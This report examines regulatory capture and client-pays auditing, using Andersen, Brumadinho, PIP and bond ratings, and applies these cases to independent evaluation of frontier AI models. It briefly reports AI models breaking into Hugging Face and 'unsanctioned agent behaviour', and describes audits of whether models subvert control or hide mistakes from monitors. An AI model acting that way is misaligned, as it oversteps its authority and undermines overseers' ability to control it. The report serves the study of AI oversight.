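| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules, known as corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

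A former congressional staffer said firms like to argue about technical details because they produce the statistics, and compared it to debating strategy with the military. Another interviewee thought some politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with AI companies in the way Kwak described in finance, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time, and no rules on general-purpose models were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU.

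The interviews therefore record what informed outsiders feared before officials held approval powers. The sample is small, and the researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals. Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that capture had already happened. Their definition of capture, like Carpenter and Moss's, requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public.

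*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses "capture" broadly, sorting companies' and governments' behaviour into 27 "mechanisms". These include lobbying, bribery, officials' ownership of shares, retaliation, funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do and presenting a company as a victim of unfair rules. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms in total.

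The most common kinds involved public argument and avoiding existing law. The team found ten cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, a public official held a stake in a company while in office. The French case was Cédric O, a former digital minister who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei's interviewees had also mentioned him, because he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

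These counts are weak evidence of how common capture is. The researchers took 25 of the articles from their own collection of articles about capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the choice of articles largely determined the result. The counts also leave out private meetings that no journalist heard about.

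The categories also left room for disagreement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They then agreed on a final list, which makes the published labels more consistent but doesn't show that another pair would choose the same ones. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, their taxonomy is a list of places to look for capture. It is useful for that, especially because it covers governments that adopt an industry's arguments without much prompting.

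### Staff who move between laboratories and government

Government testing bodies recruit from the companies they test because few other people have the necessary experience. Britain's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing centre, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. One of Wei's interviewees compared the situation with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts who had no ties to the industry and would not later work for it.

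A government can also treat such ties as disqualifying. In April 2026 the American centre appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. A recent employee of a laboratory may have a conflict of interest in judging its models and those of its competitors. But the removal came soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so officials may have objected to that company in particular.

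His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department, left after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and AP reports that in August Congress began asking why. An office with no permanent head and a small budget will find it harder to check what companies tell it, even if its staff have no past ties to them.

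A dispute arose in Britain over Matt Clifford holding posts at both Anthropic and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for AI growth, was chairing the agency when he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs at the start of September 2026. His new job involves dealing with governments outside North America. He meant to remain chair of the agency. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and accepted it with safeguards. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave the agency.

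The Guardian reported that senior members of Parliament had forced Clifford out, while he said that he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. The agency does not approve AI models, so he had no release decision to sell or bias. The episode matters more for what it shows about how governments judge conflicts of interest. Officials who knew the details had accepted the arrangement, but it ended less than a week after outsiders learned of it.

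### How Britain's testers lost access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. It relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, called "long-standing arrangements" with the companies. Those arrangements briefly failed in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. Organisations in the United States had been able to test it. Anthropic gave ITPro no explanation, and British officials spoke of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. De Zoete later told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had received access.

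A fuller explanation emerged after Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The same office received the confidential lists of customers seeking early access. A senior American official said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so either the Americans had finished testing it first or they had not applied the policy consistently.

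A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to make sure that American models were secure before partners received them. This makes some sense, because a dangerous model could fall into the wrong hands during transfer, but it means that an ally's testers may get a model too late to influence its release.

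The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeats the report and adds that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and attributes the Mythos 5.1 refusal to the American request. That explanation fits the dates and de Zoete's account, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly confirmed it.

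Shortly before losing access, the institute published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nothing links the two events, and a request that covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic explains the loss of access better than revenge for a critical report does. But the institute's staff have now lost and regained access for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work. The next time they find something embarrassing, they may soften their wording without being asked, and only comparing their drafts with the published report would reveal the change.

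## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

American developers have promised to hire outside auditors and will pay their fees, whereas taxpayers pay the salaries of government testers. This arrangement, client-pays auditing, is also normal for company accounts, bond ratings and many safety inspections. The Cohen Commission, which the American accounting profession set up to review auditors' duties, accepted in 1978 that auditors could not, in practice, be completely independent while clients hired and paid them. Most auditors presumably give honest opinions anyway, so it helps to work out when a dishonest opinion would be profitable.

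### The value of keeping a client

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has failed, and expects to lose the client by saying so. Let *F* be the present value of the profit from that client's future fees, *q* the probability that someone discovers a false pass, and *L* the loss that discovery would bring. An auditor who cares only about money is tempted to pass the client when:

*F* > *qL*.

In an invented example, a client brings an auditor $2m of profit a year and would stay for five more years, which is worth about $7.6m today at an interest rate of 10%. A small auditor has this client and some minor ones worth another $3.8m in total, so a scandal that destroyed its business would lose it $11.4m. If wrongly passing the client has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected loss is $1.1m, and the small auditor is better off passing it. A large auditor with 200 clients of this size would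 lose about $1.5bn. Its expected loss is $152m, so it would be foolish to take the risk for $7.6m.

| Invented auditor | *F* | *L* | *qL* at 10% discovery | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with one large client | $7.6m | $11.4m | $1.1m | 67% |
| Large, 200 equal clients, all leave after a scandal | $7.6m | $1,520m | $152m | 0.5% |
| Large, 200 equal clients, ten leave after a scandal | $7.6m | $76m | $7.6m | 10% |

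In a 1981 article, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that larger auditors provide better audits. She defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a fault in the client's accounts and reports it. An existing auditor earns extra profit from a client because a new one would have to spend time and money learning the business. The client can threaten to take that profit away by switching auditors. But an auditor caught cheating for one client stands to lose its profits from the others, and a larger auditor has more of those profits to lose.

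The table's last row shows how much this depends on clients leaving after a scandal. Clients have a reason to leave if staying would make investors stop trusting their accounts. A client that only needs a certificate may not mind a lenient auditor, or may even look for one. DeAngelo's argument also treats the auditor as a single decision-maker, although the person who signs an opinion usually works in one office and depends on a few clients.

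### Arthur Andersen's Houston office

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy trader in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Andersen earned $52m from Enron in 2000, $25m for the audit and $27m for other work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument the firm could easily have afforded to say no to Enron.

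Enron was the most important client of Arthur Andersen's Houston office, and the lead partner's standing in the firm depended on it. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron, whose accounting they knew to be aggressive, and decided to do so. One of them noted afterwards that the fees might reach $100m a year. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised Andersen's partners on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off the Enron work.

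The inequality also applies to an individual partner. Suppose a partner would lose $3m in future pay if the client left and $10m if a false opinion came to light. The partner has an incentive to give a false opinion unless the chance of discovery exceeds 30%, while the threshold for the large auditor in the table is only 0.5%. Between those figures, the partner gains from a false opinion that the firm should want to prevent.

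Andersen lost nearly all its business. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The partners may have underestimated the danger because earlier scandals had done them little harm. In June 2001 Andersen had paid $7m to settle charges over its audits of the waste company Waste Management, and most of its other clients had stayed.

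Enron is only one case, and it does not show that important clients usually get easier audits. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite studies which found that auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office. A partner with one huge client also has the most to fear from a scandal at that client. Enron does show that a large audit firm can fail to control one of its offices, which was one of the problems that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

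### The dam at Brumadinho

A company whose auditor refuses to pass it can look for another auditor. The mining company Vale owned a dam near Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais, Brazil, that held back wet waste from an iron ore mine. Brazilian rules required Vale to regularly obtain a declaration that the dam was stable. One danger was liquefaction, in which waterlogged waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid.

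According to prosecutors, Vale stopped using the inspection firm Tractebel after it refused to certify the dam. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that, according to prosecutors citing unnamed witnesses, Vale told Tractebel they differed over the criteria for judging safety. BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that Vale dismissed two companies that had refused to sign. Vale turned to the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

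TÜV SÜD's engineers had doubts. "Everything points that it won't pass," one wrote about the liquefaction study in May 2018, in a translation published by Fox News (2019). An email two days later described the results as leaving the engineers "in a very vulnerable position". They had calculated a safety factor of about 1.09, when the usual recommendation was 1.3. A factor of 1.09 meant the dam was roughly 9% stronger than it needed to be to stay up. In November, after both declarations, another email said that the dam had a liquefaction problem.

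The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign or risk losing the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm*. Vale's finance chief denied that senior management had seen an internal report on the dam's heightened risk. TÜV SÜD replied that its declaration described the dam's condition when it was sent to Vale, and pointed to the detailed accompanying report.

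The BBC reports that in March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that its experts could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because earlier calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". This suggests that the problem affected more than one approval. An engineer has to estimate how strong the waste is, and can turn a fail into a pass by choosing a value near the top of the plausible range. Each choice might look reasonable to a reviewer who did not know that the client needed a pass.

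State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. One prosecutor told Agência Brasil (2020) that Vale ran a system of "retaliation and reward", refusing contracts to auditors who disagreed and hiring those who gave in. After the Supreme Court sent the case to the federal courts, prosecutors filed the charges again in January 2023. Seven years after the collapse, no criminal court had reached a verdict.

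Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7bn to repair the damage from the collapse, and in 2023 it paid $55.9m to settle US charges that it had misled investors about its dams. In Germany, people affected by the collapse and two charities filed complaints with the Munich public prosecutor against TÜV SÜD and one of its employees, accusing the parent company of failing to stop its subsidiary from issuing the declaration (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The safety business*). Claimants have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich.

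The emails are good evidence that TÜV SÜD's engineers signed despite serious doubts, but weaker evidence of why they did. The BBC found some sign that inspectors worried about losing contracts, but left open whether Vale had pressured TÜV SÜD and how far up TÜV SÜD's management the decision went.

Opinion shopping can also produce a wrongful approval when every auditor is honest. Suppose an honest auditor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe dam. If the owner asks three auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The public sees the favourable opinion but not the refusals. A developer could do the same with a model, as long as the auditors who refused kept quiet.

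### The breast implants that nobody tested

Both Andersen and TÜV SÜD had signs of trouble in front of them. An auditor can also check so little that it never finds any.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European rules required a private certifier to approve makers of such devices, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland had to assess the implant's design documents and PIP's quality control system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in those documents.

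TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times in about ten years, by appointment. It never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French officials discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud much earlier.

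TÜV Rheinland said that it was also a victim of the fraud and had done what the rules required. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this defence in 2017, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or make surprise visits, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The Paris appeal court did not find TÜV Rheinland negligent until 2021.

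The inequality *F* > *qL* describes an auditor who already knows that the client has failed. TÜV Rheinland may never have known, in which case its work lacked what DeAngelo treats as the first half of audit quality, discovering the problem. Client-pays auditing can also make discovery less likely, because a client comparing quotes has no reason to pay extra for surprise visits or laboratory tests.

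An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a developer's safety procedures and interviewing its staff without testing the model that customers use. The report might accurately describe a good procedure for finding dangerous cyber capabilities, even if engineers skipped it before the last release.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Individual scandals are a poor guide to how often payment sways an opinion, because people rarely write about audits that go well. Bond ratings allow a better test. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and researchers can compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond.

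Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

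Before the switch, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise, about 20% of a rating category, cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Any general change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so Moody's ratings serve as a control. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

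A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. Companies may share more information with an agency they pay, and S&P may have rated them too harshly when it had less information. The pattern in fees favours Jiang and colleagues' explanation, though large issuers may also have had more useful information to share. Perhaps analysts became both better informed and a little more generous to good customers.

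*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) also finds that rating agencies were more lenient with their most profitable clients, even after the American government had penalised the agencies for inflating ratings before the financial crisis. S&P agreed to pay about $1.4bn in 2015 and Moody's about $864m in 2017. In the inequality, penalties like these should raise *L*. But they came many years after the inflated ratings, and the analysts who assigned those ratings didn't pay them.

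### Analysts who joined the firms they rated

Analysts can also benefit personally from pleasing a client who might hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies, before and after the period leading up to the move. The analysts inflated ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, and those ratings became less informative. The same analysts showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other companies, which makes it unlikely that they were simply optimistic.

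Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about such moves. She followed 245 Moody's analysts who, between 2000 and 2009, rated 24,406 securities backed by assets such as mortgages. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank, but only 13% joined one whose deals they had rated. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues was 78% more likely to get such a job. A similar increase in the chance of being hired seems to have improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, presumably because analysts worked harder when they had a better chance of getting a good job.

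Kempf also found that analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank, but general optimism did not improve their chances. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) suggests that this distinction explains why studies of the revolving door reach different answers. Studies tend to find favouritism when people join a firm they have recently judged, as with the patent examiners, and to find that employers reward skill when people join the industry more widely, as with the SEC's lawyers.

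This is only partly reassuring, because Kempf measured accuracy by comparing analysts with their colleagues at Moody's, using later corrections to ratings and, as a check, actual losses. The most accurate analyst could still have been much too generous if everyone else was too, and the agencies did badly overrate mortgage securities in those years. Her results are therefore better evidence about who got hired than about the overall quality of the ratings.

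The results suggest that it is better to bar AI auditors from joining a developer whose model they have just judged than to bar them from joining any AI company.

### Vehicle inspectors with competitors down the street

Motorists in New York can choose where to have their car's emissions tested. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied the garages. Garages make much more from repairs. One popular car needed over $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross profit. Car owners were 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that had failed their car.

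In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, then compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same broad area. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned roughly one in every 80 fails into a pass.

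Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways, and Bennett and colleagues used several comparisons to rule out those differences as the cause of the higher pass rates. Some garages tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.

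The best comparison is between cars built from 1996 to 2000 and newer cars, in which one kind of cheating was harder to hide. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets a set of indicators that switch back on only after some driving. The older cars could take the test with two indicators still off, and the newer cars with only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If competition had raised pass rates by making garages better at repairs, the newer cars should have passed more often too.

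New garages responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones did. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. This fits DeAngelo's argument, since a new business has little reputation to lose. It also fits Shleifer and Vishny's point about applicants shopping around for a lenient official.

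Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that inspection stations in Chile began to misreport results as soon as they had to compete. The study suggests giving each market to a single station as a remedy. Doing so lowered approval rates and cut emissions permanently without making the service worse, and companies could still compete for the right to run the station.

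Most firms in the new market for AI auditing will be new entrants. If developers can choose freely among them, the firms with the least experience and the fewest other clients will be under the most pressure to please. Having a single auditor would stop auditors competing to be lenient, but its mistakes would affect every developer, and the industry would have only one organisation to win over. Chile's remedy also works partly because a car test has a definite result. Auditors of AI models have much more room to disagree honestly, so a low pass rate would be less clearly a good sign.

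### When reputation and liability restrain an auditor

The usual defence of client-pays auditing is that an auditor's business depends on trust, so no single fee is worth a reputation for lying. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, sets out this argument but notes evidence that who pays still affects ratings. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* supports the defence with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound whether or not the client pays. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' use of them, for example to decide how much capital a bank must hold. A bank that needs a high rating to satisfy a rule has less reason to care whether the rating is right. The same could happen if a law made an auditor's certificate a condition of releasing an AI model.

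People harmed by a bad audit may also sue the auditor. But courts have been wary of making auditors pay everyone who relied on them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, because the lender had no contract with the firm and the potential claims had no clear limit. Later courts have allowed more claims, but people with no relationship to the auditor still often have difficulty suing over their losses.

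Reputation and liability work best when a failure is visible, comes soon after the audit, and can be traced to the auditor. Enron's failure met all three conditions well enough to destroy Andersen, because investors lost their money within a year of Andersen's last full audit and Andersen's name was on the accounts. The garages face almost no such threat, because nobody whose asthma gets worse can identify the garage that passed the polluting car. PIP's implants were an intermediate case, because the ruptures became visible only after years and the certifier could argue that PIP had deceived it.

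Even when all three conditions hold, they may not be enough. The dam's collapse was highly visible, and it came four months after TÜV SÜD's second declaration, which carried the company's name. The engineers may have expected the dam to stand for many years, as unsafe dams often do. The prospect of failure restrains an auditor only to the extent that failure seems likely on the day of signing, and it can seem unlikely even when the danger is unacceptable.

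### Whether these conditions hold for frontier AI

An auditor would hear about nearly every case in which it was allegedly too strict, but only some of those in which it was too lenient. A client always notices when an audit delays a safe model, and will complain at once. Harm from a model that should not have been approved is sometimes noticed too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a technology company able to notice. But if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim sees an attack and may never learn that a model was involved.

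How quickly a bad audit is exposed depends on the kind of harm it missed. Users find many weaknesses in a model's safeguards within days of its release, and an auditor that had just declared those safeguards strong would look foolish. Reputation gives auditors much less reason to be careful about rare disasters. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident while in use. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and clients might then take the auditor's clean record as evidence that stricter audits are unnecessary.

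Traceability is the weakest of the three. A developer and its auditor could each blame changes made to the model after testing. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. Outsiders would also need to know what the auditor tested and concluded, but they can't find out if the opinion is private or the contract limits what the auditor may publish.

The small number of frontier developers also weakens DeAngelo's protection. If all of an auditor's clients are worth the same and all would leave after a scandal, the chance of discovery needed to deter the auditor is one divided by the number of clients. That chance would need to be about 17% for a specialist that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, and 50% for one that audited only two of them.

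The damage from a dangerous model could also be far larger than the auditor could pay for. If a wrongful approval led to $10bn of harm and the auditor's business was worth $20m, the auditor could pay no more than $20m plus whatever its insurance covered. Large accounting firms have more to lose, and they have thousands of other clients. But they would have to hire or borrow most of the expertise needed to test a frontier model. The partner who signed the opinion might also still depend on a single developer, as Andersen's partner in Houston depended on Enron.

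## How independent today's frontier AI evaluators are

By late 2026, small research groups were examining frontier models inside the companies that build them, and some refused the companies' money. Refusing payment removes the main temptation in audits paid for by the client. But an evaluator still needs the developer's models, records and staff, and it usually gets them only if the developer agrees. The developer can therefore decide what the evaluator sees, whom it talks to and whether it comes back.

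### Two pledges and a one-page accord

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers or work against them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The paper also notes that a model can do serious harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. It proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

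In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI and promised "employee-like access". On 22 September OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

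The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding", followed a week later. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC (2026) reported. Because of the "or", a company might satisfy this wording by choosing an evaluator, without anyone certifying anything. The accord does not explain how the reviews should work.

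Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It decided to pay Faculty directly because it considered the work urgent, but said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit known for measuring what AI systems can do on their own, would look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would review OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would help monitor and debug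 training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this work also supported its commitments under the accord.

OpenAI says that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. The other three agreements are closer to oversight, and their terms differ in ways that affect how much the public will learn.

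| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert control, and whether safeguards would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Size | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Two assessments, the second subject to a final agreement |
| Freedom to choose what to examine | Within agreed claims, models and periods | Selected tests and a handful of models | METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
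| Money from OpenAI | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers |
| Contact with employees | Only people OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names | No interviews mentioned in its published terms | Unclear |
| Main limits on publication | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI may remove confidential information |

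In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as privileged but "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who sets the scope

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that tests designed to provoke subversion fail to do so, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information would look bad.

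In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

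The dispute concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors. He said they also had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. So the disagreement may be about whether this run is the first stage of Apollo's work or all of it.

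The answer matters because the four claims need different evidence. Records from one run might show whether that run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, but they would provide little evidence of whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them for ordinary work. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, argued in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

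A narrow scope also makes good news less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that a model works against its developer. An evaluator with broad access would notice this 80% of the time, an evaluator with narrow access would notice it 20% of the time, and neither would raise a false alarm. After a clean report from the evaluator with broad access, the chance that the model is bad falls to:

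(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

After a clean report from the evaluator with narrow access, it is still:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%.

Both reports could truthfully say that the evaluator found no sign of subversion. A reader can tell them apart only if the evaluator explains what it was unable to check. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) therefore treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

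METR's experience shows that the quality of an evaluator's evidence can depend on its persistence. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They noticed gaps in the data and stayed longer, spending six days there over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI may have had trouble assembling the records, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got. But if they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on less complete evidence.

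### Which employees an evaluator may talk to

Apollo's staff can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. If other employees approach them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). They must also keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers.

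Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

OpenAI has a legitimate worry that an engineer explaining a safety test might let slip how the company trains its models, and that the evaluator might work with a competitor the following month. But the rule is hardest on employees with something awkward to report. An engineer who knew that colleagues had skipped a safety test would have to approach Apollo knowing that OpenAI would learn of the conversation.

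Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI could use this power to keep out a spy or somebody with shares in a rival, but it could also reject a researcher who had embarrassed the company. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to give a reason.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

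A few weeks before announcing the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed that account and said it was still finalising contracts with evaluators.

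Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a useful document may also break a rule about sensitive information, and the company may enforce that rule more eagerly because it dislikes what the evaluator might find. To tell retaliation from ordinary enforcement, an investigator would want to know what the three shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators, but none of this is public.

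Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an outsider. An embedded evaluator would have trouble noticing this, because a frightened employee is as quiet as one with nothing to report.

### When an employee does talk

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI officially states that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

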